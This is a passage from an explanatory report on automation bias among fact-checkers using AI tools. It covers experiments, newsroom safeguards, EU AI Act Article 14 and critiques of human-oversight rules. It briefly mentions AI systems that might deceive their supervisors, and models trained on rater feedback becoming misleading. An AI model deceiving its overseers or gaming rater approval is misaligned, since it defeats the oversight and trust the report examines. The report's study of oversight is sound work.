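| Journalists | 88% | 89% |

The AI was right on 75% of the items. Journalists working alone were more accurate than crowdworkers using the AI. Written explanations helped crowdworkers the most. With them, crowdworkers were not significantly less accurate than journalists, but only about ten journalists saw that version, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. The journalists' accuracy hardly changed with any version.

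After seeing the AI's rating, both groups became more accurate on the items it had rated correctly and less accurate on the two it had rated wrongly. This suggests that the journalists did not ignore the AI, even though their overall accuracy rose by only one point. For example, a gain of four points on six items and a loss of eight points on the other two would produce an overall gain of one point.

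Schmitt and colleagues also measured how far each person moved towards the AI's rating:

reliance = (second rating − first rating) ÷ (AI's rating − first rating)

The score was limited to between 0 and 1. If someone rates a story 20% truthful and changes to 50% after seeing the AI's rating of 80%, they have moved halfway and score 0.5. Journalists and crowdworkers both moved less towards the AI's rating when it was wrong, and journalists moved much less than crowdworkers.

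This is the best direct evidence that experience protects people against wrong advice. But the researchers had the AI err on one clearly true story and one clearly fake one, so that its errors would be easier to notice. Journalists might have been less likely to resist a subtler error. The researchers also recruited the journalists through media outlets, so they were not necessarily fact-checkers.

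Journalists who rated their own information skills highly lost less accuracy when the AI was wrong. This is weak evidence, because the researchers divided only 27 journalists into three skill levels. Crowdworkers' self-ratings were also slightly higher than journalists' (5.73 compared with 5.67 out of 7), although the crowdworkers were much less accurate. Editors should therefore not rely on self-ratings to decide whose work needs more checking.

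Explanations led the journalists to trust the tool more overall but did not make them noticeably more accurate. *Beyond Transparency*, a paper on a similar study that may use some of the same data, reports that participants found the explanations useful and clear but did not consistently perform better with them.

### AI errors that journalists performed on camera

Journalists may have less protection when a tool does a task they have little experience with. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (Wang, Lua and colleagues, 2025) describes a 14-week study of five student journalists who turned news articles into short videos for TikTok. A tool based on GPT-4 suggested characters and drafted scripts. The students edited the scripts, performed them on camera and showed the videos to an editor, who was one of the researchers.

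The editor identified 15 major problems, which required reshooting the whole video, and 19 minor ones. She attributed 11 of the major problems and 15 of the minor ones to the AI. Two professional television journalists then made three videos each. The editor attributed four of the six major problems in their videos and five of the eight minor ones to the AI.

The journalists had spoken these lines aloud, so they had not simply overlooked them. One professional journalist performed a line about "training my own railings". When the editor asked whether this was a real expression, the journalist replied, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing." Wang and colleagues suggest that journalists deferred to the AI because they were new to making this kind of video.

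The task was rewriting rather than verification, and most problems concerned tone, length or clarity. A fact-checker who misses an awkward phrase might still catch a false statistic. However, some scripts contained too few facts, and one used "a little bird told me" where a news report should have named its source.

The AI's large share of the errors does not show that it made the videos worse. The students used the tool for 20 of their 26 videos, and the editor blamed the AI for errors in scripts it had drafted, even if a student had later edited the script. The study also had no comparison group working without the tool. One student made three videos without it, and all three contained too little information to publish.

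Both professionals' third attempts produced videos that needed no edits. Wang and colleagues report that, once the editor had pointed out the AI's mistakes, both professionals corrected them almost immediately. This suggests that experience helps people learn a tool's weaknesses quickly, but the evidence comes from only two people, who were also getting used to a new format.

### Can using AI weaken a person's skill?

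If people do less checking themselves, they may lose some of the skill that helps them notice a tool's mistakes. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, tested this with 67 lay people in the United States and Britain. Each person took part in three sessions over four weeks, and each session had three steps:

1. Participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake. Two were real and two were AI-generated.
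2. They discussed the same items with a chatbot, which searched the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer. They then judged the items again.
3. They judged four new items without the chatbot.

| Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| With the chatbot, compared with just before using it | +21.3 points |
| Without help at the start of the session, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 points (not significant) |
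| Without help after using the chatbot, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 points |

The decline in the last row came almost entirely from fake items, on which accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks.

The study's results are weaker than MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* suggested in June 2026, when it compared the effect to the way GPS has weakened people's navigation skills. If people had permanently lost skill, they should also have done worse at the start of later sessions, before they used the chatbot. They did 6.8 points worse there, but this could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7.

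Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or fatigue may explain part of the larger drop. They had no group that did the same tasks without AI, and such a group might also have become less careful by week 4 because the task was no longer new.

Some participants noticed that they were doing less work. One said in week 4 that the chatbot had checked several sources for them, "so I was fairly passive in this process". Others thought they had learned from the AI how to spot false stories, although participants as a group had not improved.

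Fact-checkers practise far more than these participants did, which may protect them. But Rani and colleagues cite a study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer on their own after using an AI tool, so professionals may also lose skill. No one appears to have run a similar test with fact-checkers. In Google DeepMind's study, raters became more accurate at working without help as the study went on, so repeated use of an AI tool does not always reduce skill.

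Loss of skill would also make over-reliance harder to measure. Suppose fact-checkers get 30% of a set of claims wrong without a tool and 50% wrong when the tool misleads them, so over-reliance is 20 percentage points. If their error rate without the tool later rises to 45% and the other rate stays at 50%, measured over-reliance falls to five points. The newsroom would seem to have improved, when its staff had only become worse at checking claims without the tool.

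### Judging before seeing the tool's answer

Fact-checkers could record their own judgement before looking at the tool's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this design in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with one that made people wait for the AI's advice and one that made them ask for it. In an experiment with 199 people, the three designs, taken together, reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's suggestion and explanation straight away. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so staff may resist such a rule.

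Judging an item before seeing the AI's rating does not fully protect against wrong advice. Everyone in the study by Schmitt and colleagues did this, and both groups still became less accurate when the AI was wrong. Nobody saw the AI's rating first, so the study cannot show whether doing so would have made them even less accurate.

A possible drawback is that people who have committed to an answer may refuse to change it when the tool is right. Rani and colleagues' participants usually did change a wrong first answer, doing so in 81% of conversations, and they kept a right one 99% of the time. However, the researchers had removed the six news items that the chatbot misjudged in testing, so these figures do not show how people respond to wrong advice.

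The time fact-checkers need to record their own judgement before asking the tool depends on how thorough that judgement must be. Writing down a first impression of a video takes a minute, but that impression may be little better than a guess. A well-founded verdict on a claim about immigration could take an hour of searching, which would use up most of the time the tool was meant to save. One compromise is to spend a few minutes finding the most relevant primary source and write down what it shows before asking the tool.

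### Opening every source the tool cites

Opening the cited sources can reveal invented references and misread figures, but not a revised table that the tool failed to cite. At three minutes per source, an answer with eight links takes 24 minutes to check. This is probably worthwhile before publication, but people tend to skip this kind of work when they are busy or trust the tool.

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes, but only 13% said they always did. A quarter mentioned comparing the output with other sources.

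These were members of the public, many of whom used AI for unimportant tasks. Fact-checkers are probably more careful, but some of the reasons people gave for not checking could apply in a newsroom. One person had stopped checking after using AI for a long time and coming to trust it. Another wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

About 11% said they checked when an answer looked suspicious. This habit saves time, but it fails when a wrong answer looks plausible. Requiring staff to open every source avoids this problem if they comply, and software could record whether they do.

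### Planting known errors and logging overrides

A newsroom can plant errors to find out whether its staff catch them. Airport security software similarly adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags. An editor could change a date or verdict in a few of the tool's answers and see whether the fact-checkers noticed. The system would have to reveal each planted error before publication.

Planted errors may also keep people attentive. If a tool is wrong only once in 100 answers, a fact-checker who handles five answers a day will see about one error a month. Planting one error a week would regularly give her something to find. No study seems to have tested whether this improves fact-checkers' work.

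Measuring performance accurately this way takes more effort. If staff catch 14 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of their catch rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 88%. If they catch 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 60% to 79%, but at 15 minutes per check, those 100 would take 25 hours of staff time.

The planted errors also need to resemble the tool's real ones. If an editor plants only obvious mistakes, staff may catch nearly all of them and still miss a figure from the wrong year. Editors could keep a file of real errors found after publication and model the planted ones on them.

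Logging overrides takes almost no staff time if the software does it automatically. Editors can use the log to decide which mistakes to discuss with staff, though it doesn't stop anyone from accepting a wrong answer. With planted errors, they could also use it to see whether people who missed an error had opened the source that contradicted it. Wang and colleagues suggest recording which text or images AI produced so that editors know where to look.

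### Training by simulation

General warnings are a weak form of training. For example, reminding pilots about the other signs of an engine fire did not stop them from acting on a false fire message. Simulation lets people practise the whole decision, including when a tool is wrong and a deadline is close.

One of the creators of *Dungeons & Deepfakes* has turned the game into a training platform with AI-generated scenarios. A small pilot assessed its feasibility, usability and teaching potential and found the approach workable, but did not measure whether trainees later made fewer errors at work. A proper test would randomly assign some fact-checkers to the training and, several weeks later, give everyone the same set of right and wrong tool outputs.

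The test set would need to include both right and wrong answers, because training can make people too suspicious. Suppose a group accepts 40 of 100 wrong answers before training and 20 afterwards. If it also rejects 30 more of 900 right answers than before, it has avoided 20 mistakes but made 30 new ones.

How a trainer or tool gives feedback may matter too. Rani and colleagues found that people whose chatbot asked guiding questions did slightly worse while using it but tended to be better at spotting fake items afterwards. When a chatbot asks what looks odd about a picture, the user has to inspect it, which they don't have to do if the chatbot gives the answer.

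This evidence is tentative because the researchers looked at 21 conversational strategies and did not assign them at random. The result for guiding questions was barely significant (p = 0.047), and with so many comparisons, one like it could easily occur by chance. Asking participants about their confidence was associated with worse performance afterwards, so questions that seem to encourage reflection may not always help.

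Training also takes time away from fact-checking. A half-day simulation for ten people takes about 40 hours of staff time, and staff may need to repeat it when the tool changes. Feedback from an editor on real drafts might take less time, and it apparently worked quickly for the two television journalists.

### Tools to monitor a fact-checker's own biases

Fact-checkers have proposed using software to monitor and reduce their own potential biases. The proposal was among 11 ideas from design sessions that Liu, Das and colleagues (2023) held with 22 professional fact-checkers for *Human-centered NLP Fact-checking*. Participants described how they work and what they needed from AI, and the researchers explained existing language technology so that participants could match it to their tasks.

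The study shows that professionals are willing to consider that their judgement may need checking. The tools were only design ideas, though, so it does not show that they would reduce bias. A useful tool might compare the claims a team has checked with the wider range of claims circulating, or flag when someone has accepted 50 answers in a row without opening a source.

Such a monitor could also be wrong. If it gives no warning, fact-checkers may assume their work is balanced and stop looking for bias themselves, which would be an omission error.

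### What a second reader adds

How much an editor's approval helps depends on whether the editor tends to miss the same errors as the fact-checker.

Suppose a tool gives 100 wrong answers and the fact-checker misses 30 of them. If the editor independently misses 30% of those 30, nine errors get through. But if the editor sees the same tool output and finds the same explanation convincing, he may miss 80% of them, letting 24 through.

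The editor could miss 30% of the errors in both cases. In the second, he might miss 24 of the 30 errors that the fact-checker missed, but only six of the 70 that she caught. Testing each person separately would not reveal this overlap, so a newsroom would need to see which errors both of them miss.

*FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026), a review of research on AI in journalism, describes several ways editorial judgement can pass to language models without anyone deciding that it should. One is that a model can imitate the institution's voice. An editor who reads a draft in house style, with sources and a confident verdict, may assume that someone has already checked it.

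The editor could reduce shared mistakes by looking at some of the evidence before seeing the tool's answer. The next example extends the previous one to 1,000 claims, of which the tool gets 100 wrong. It assumes that an editor who first checks the main source catches half the errors the fact-checker missed. All times and error rates are invented.

| What the editor does | Time per claim | Errors published | Editor's hours per error prevented |
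|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 minutes | 30 | – |
| Reads the draft and the tool's output | 10 minutes | 24 | 28 |
| Checks the main source before seeing the tool's answer | 20 minutes | 15 | 22 |
| Repeats the whole check independently | 60 minutes | 9 | 48 |

With these numbers, checking the main source first takes the least time per error prevented. Repeating the whole check prevents the most errors, but it would take 1,000 hours, so a newsroom might reserve it for claims where a mistake would do serious harm. Different error rates could change this ranking, and no study seems to have measured them for pairs of fact-checkers and editors.

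The editor in Wang and colleagues' study caught many errors that journalists had accepted, which shows that a second reader can help. She reviewed finished videos and was alert to the AI's mistakes because she was also studying the tool. But the study counted only the errors she noticed, so we don't know how many she missed.

In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone on simulated flight tasks. The crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation failed to flag and to follow its wrong instructions. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss unflagged events.

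Unlike two people watching the same instruments, a fact-checker and an editor work one after the other, but in both arrangements each person may expect the other to catch mistakes. If the fact-checker in the example becomes less careful because an editor will read her work, she might miss 40 of the 100 errors instead of 30. An editor who misses 80% of those 40 would let 32 through, more than the 30 the fact-checker would have missed if she had worked carefully without an editor.

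## What does this imply for human oversight of AI?

Human oversight of AI means that a person monitors an AI system and can reject its output or stop it. Fact-checkers do a small version of this job when they review a tool's verdict, as do caseworkers reviewing a risk score and police officers reviewing a facial recognition match. They all judge the output without knowing the right answer, and often in a hurry.

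Jain and colleagues chose fact verification for their Google DeepMind experiments because they consider it a safety problem that people already find difficult. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, so if raters reward answers that only look accurate, training can make a model more misleading.

### Where the comparison fails

Fact-checkers can often find evidence that doesn't come from the tool, such as an official table or an earlier copy of a photograph, but many other people who oversee AI cannot. For example, if a judge jails a defendant because a tool gave them a high risk score, nobody learns whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released.

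Fact-checkers also publish their reasoning, so readers can find mistakes. PolitiFact updated its article on the Nobel Prize after Caulfield, an outside reader, looked into it. But someone whose benefits claim is denied may never see the score that counted against her, and a correction may come too late to help.

People who oversee AI in these fields will probably find it harder than fact-checkers do to catch a machine's errors. Other overseers may find it easier, such as programmers who can run AI-written code to see whether it works.

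A deepfake detector also makes mistakes without concealing them. Researchers who study oversight of advanced AI worry about systems that might deceive their supervisors, and evidence about ordinary errors may not apply to those systems.

### What Article 14 says about automation bias

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. The relevant text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, covers only AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

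- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- keep in mind that people may follow the output automatically or trust it too much
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system

Awareness of automation bias is weak protection against it. The DeepMind raters still followed wrong verdicts, even though they saw a warning beside each one. A provider could argue that a paragraph in the manual is enough to make users aware of the bias.

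Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and that the Act's drafting history does not explain why. They also argue that the causes of the bias do not match the way the law divides responsibility between providers and deployers, the organisations that use the systems. For example, a provider decides whether the screen shows a verdict or only evidence, while a deployer decides how many cases each reviewer must finish in a day.

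Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately, which makes shared mistakes less likely. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

### Does Article 14 cover fact-checking tools?

Article 14 probably does not cover the tools that fact-checkers use in newsrooms. The Act treats a system as high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or if its intended use appears in Annex III, an exhaustive list. The list includes uses in hiring, credit scoring, policing and the courts, but not checking claims for publication.

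The closest entry, point 8(b), covers systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. A fact-check of a politician may change some votes, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say the system must be intended for that purpose. Its output must also reach people directly, whereas a claim detector's output usually goes only to staff. The draft adds that media outlets fall outside this entry in many cases, with possible exceptions including outlets run by a party and those that offer voting advice applications.

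A chatbot that answers the public's questions about politicians is a less clear case. *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), an analysis by the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), reads the draft as treating a general-purpose chatbot like a voting advice tool if nothing prevents it from answering election questions. EPD wants the Commission to state this rule more clearly. Fact-checking organisations that build chatbots for the public may need to follow this issue, even if the Act does not restrict the tools their staff use.

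The same deepfake detector could be high-risk in police work, because the Commission's draft includes tools that police use to check whether a video presented as evidence is authentic. Classification depends on the use the provider intends, so a detector sold only to newsrooms would not become high-risk just because it made more mistakes.

The draft excludes search, translation and transcription tools from this police category because they do not assess whether evidence is reliable. This approach deals with commission errors better than omission errors. A search tool that fails to retrieve a witness statement could damage an investigation as much as a wrong deepfake score, but Article 14 would not apply to the tool unless another entry covered it.

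The draft says that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk rules simply by requiring a person to be involved. Providers can claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, and the way people work with the system can help show that a task is preparatory.

None of these duties applies yet. Those for Annex III systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

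The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to a lack of technical standards, which companies can follow to show that they comply. By October, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management. The standards still in development could specify what providers must do about automation bias beyond making users aware of it.

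### Can a rule requiring oversight do harm?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveys 41 such policies. He argues that they are flawed, partly because the evidence suggests that people cannot do the job the policies give them. People follow wrong outputs, and when they override an algorithm, they often make the decision worse, as studies of judges have found.

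The second flaw is that if oversight doesn't work, a rule requiring it makes a faulty tool look safe enough to use and lets the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility when the tool fails.

A newsroom could make the same mistake. Suppose two out of three of a detector's flags are wrong. An editor would never publish its results unchecked, but agrees to buy it because a person will review every flag. If the reviewers tend to believe the flags, the editor has adopted a bad detector because of a review process that doesn't make it safe.

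Working conditions make good review less likely. Green said overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (quoted in *Green*, a university news item by Hindi, 2025).

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. A government agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its reviewers can do what it expects of them. The public would review both before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

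One reply is that oversight can work if it is well designed. Green's own survey includes a counterexample from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there who screen calls about possible child neglect followed an algorithm's risk scores less often when a technical fault had made the scores wrong. In the DeepMind experiments, people and AI together were 91.3% accurate, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

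The DeepMind result shows that human oversight can improve on an AI that is more accurate than most of its reviewers. But the researchers first had to find out where the AI was weak and which kind of help worked in those cases, and the benefit of that help later faded. This supports Green's demand that organisations test their oversight before relying on it.

Green's second claim is harder to test, because it depends on what agencies would have done without the rule. The rule did harm if it led them to accept a faulty tool they would otherwise have rejected. But if they would have used the tool with no review at all, even weak oversight may have prevented some mistakes.

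### When do people and AI beat the better of the two?

People with AI help often do better than people without it, but it is harder for them to do better than the AI alone. If they do worse than the AI alone, the organisation would have made fewer errors by accepting every output.

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled the results of earlier experiments in a meta-analysis. As Jain and colleagues summarise it, human-AI teams frequently do worse than one of the two would alone. Teams are more likely to succeed when people are better than the AI at the task, and when the AI does only part of it.

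Earlier fact-checking experiments had mixed results on this test. Lay people who read ChatGPT's explanations were right slightly less often than ChatGPT (74% compared with 78%), so they would have done better by accepting all its verdicts. In Schmitt and colleagues' study, crowdworkers who saw the AI's ratings did better than they or the AI did alone, but the researchers had designed the AI's two errors to be noticeable.

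*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, from May 2026, tested a wider range of tasks. More than 420 lay people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered questions that tested specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, understanding of long texts and the ability to detect deception. Excluding one test that was too easy for the model, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the majority answer among people was right 49.9% of the time. Choosing between the two answers based on each side's confidence raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain too small for the study to distinguish from chance.

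People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, or 89 in every 1,000. The other figures imply that the model was right and people wrong on about 279. Always preferring the people's answer would therefore correct 89 errors and introduce about 279.

Someone who always knew which side to believe could have reached about 78%. The model's confidence was a poor guide to which side was right because it was similar for right and wrong answers, and on the deception tests it distinguished them no better than chance. An organisation that asked people to review only the model's least confident answers could therefore miss many of the deception cases it most wanted them to catch.

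The Top-2 assistance in this study showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where it had low confidence. People gained 17.4 points when the model was right and 5.3 points on the 76 questions it got wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant. Their overall accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, barely higher than the model's 37.7%. The researchers call this over-reliance, but it does not meet the definition based on the subtraction used earlier. When the model was wrong, people mostly failed to benefit from its help, but they did no worse than they had without it. They tended to settle on the first suggestion, even when the second was correct, and some used a wrong suggestion as a shortcut on tedious questions.

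These numbers are small, since 5.3 points on 76 questions is about four questions. The participants were also lay people, and experts might have caught more errors on the specialist questions. But newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-5-mini, which probably leaves lay reviewers fewer to catch.

### When the tool is more accurate than the reviewer

Suppose a tool is right about 95% of claims and a fact-checker working alone is right about 80%. Every verdict is either true or false, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right:

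odds that the tool is right = (0.95 × 0.20) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80) = 4.75

The tool is right in about 83% of its disagreements with the fact-checker. If she overrode it every time, she would reject 23% of its verdicts, and the error rate would rise from 5% to 20% because she would always be publishing her own answers.

Suppose a fact-checker finds an original document of a kind that gives the right answer 99% of the time. If it contradicts the tool, and its errors are independent of the tool's, the chance that the tool is right falls to about 16%. She should then override the tool, even though it is generally more accurate than she is. A feeling that something is off is a good reason to keep looking, but it rarely justifies rejecting a very accurate tool's verdict.

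Fact-checkers are well placed to find evidence that is not online, because they can phone an official, request an unpublished document or ask an expert whether a figure is realistic. As tools get better at searching the web, this evidence probably becomes a larger part of what a reviewer can add.

People can also help if they make different kinds of errors from the AI. In the May 2026 study, people did well on factual questions that a single search could answer, while the model did well on questions that required several steps. In the deception tests, people noticed signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the model caught more technical threats. People scored higher than the model on one of these tests (83.3% compared with 81.7%), but by only one question out of 60.

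A reviewer can also be accountable for a verdict, which is valuable even when she does not make it more accurate. A named person can explain the verdict to the politician it concerns, answer complaints and correct the article. But holding her responsible is fair only if she had the time and authority to reach a different conclusion. Otherwise she takes the blame for the tool's mistakes while the people who chose it avoid scrutiny, a problem close to the one Green warns about.

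### Why an override rate is not enough

Article 14 requires that people be able to override a high-risk system, but it does not specify how to assess whether they do so well. An organisation might report how often its reviewers override the tool. That figure is easy to collect, but very different reviewers can have the same rate.

In an invented example, a tool gives 1,000 true-or-false verdicts, of which 50 are wrong. Three reviewers each override 60 of them, or 6%.

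| Reviewer | Wrong verdicts overridden | Right verdicts overridden | Errors in the final verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Careful | 45 | 15 | 20 |
| Distrustful | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| Chooses at random | 3 | 57 | 104 |

The careful reviewer removes more than half of the errors, while the other two make the results worse than no review. When verdicts are either true or false, a reviewer who overrides some of them reduces errors only if more than half of the overridden verdicts were wrong.

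A change in the override rate is also hard to interpret. If it falls from 6% to 3% over a year, the tool may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking. Setting a target rate would not help, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting verdicts at random. The rate also excludes claims that a detector never flagged and sources that a search assistant never found.

An independent check of the 60 overrides would distinguish these reviewers, since 45 of the careful reviewer's were right and only ten of the distrustful one's. But a reviewer who made only one override, and was right, would pass that check perfectly and still let 49 errors through. The organisation therefore also needs to check a random sample of the verdicts each reviewer accepted. In a sample of 100, it would find about five errors on average for the reviewer who made one override, and about one error in every two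 samples for the careful reviewer.
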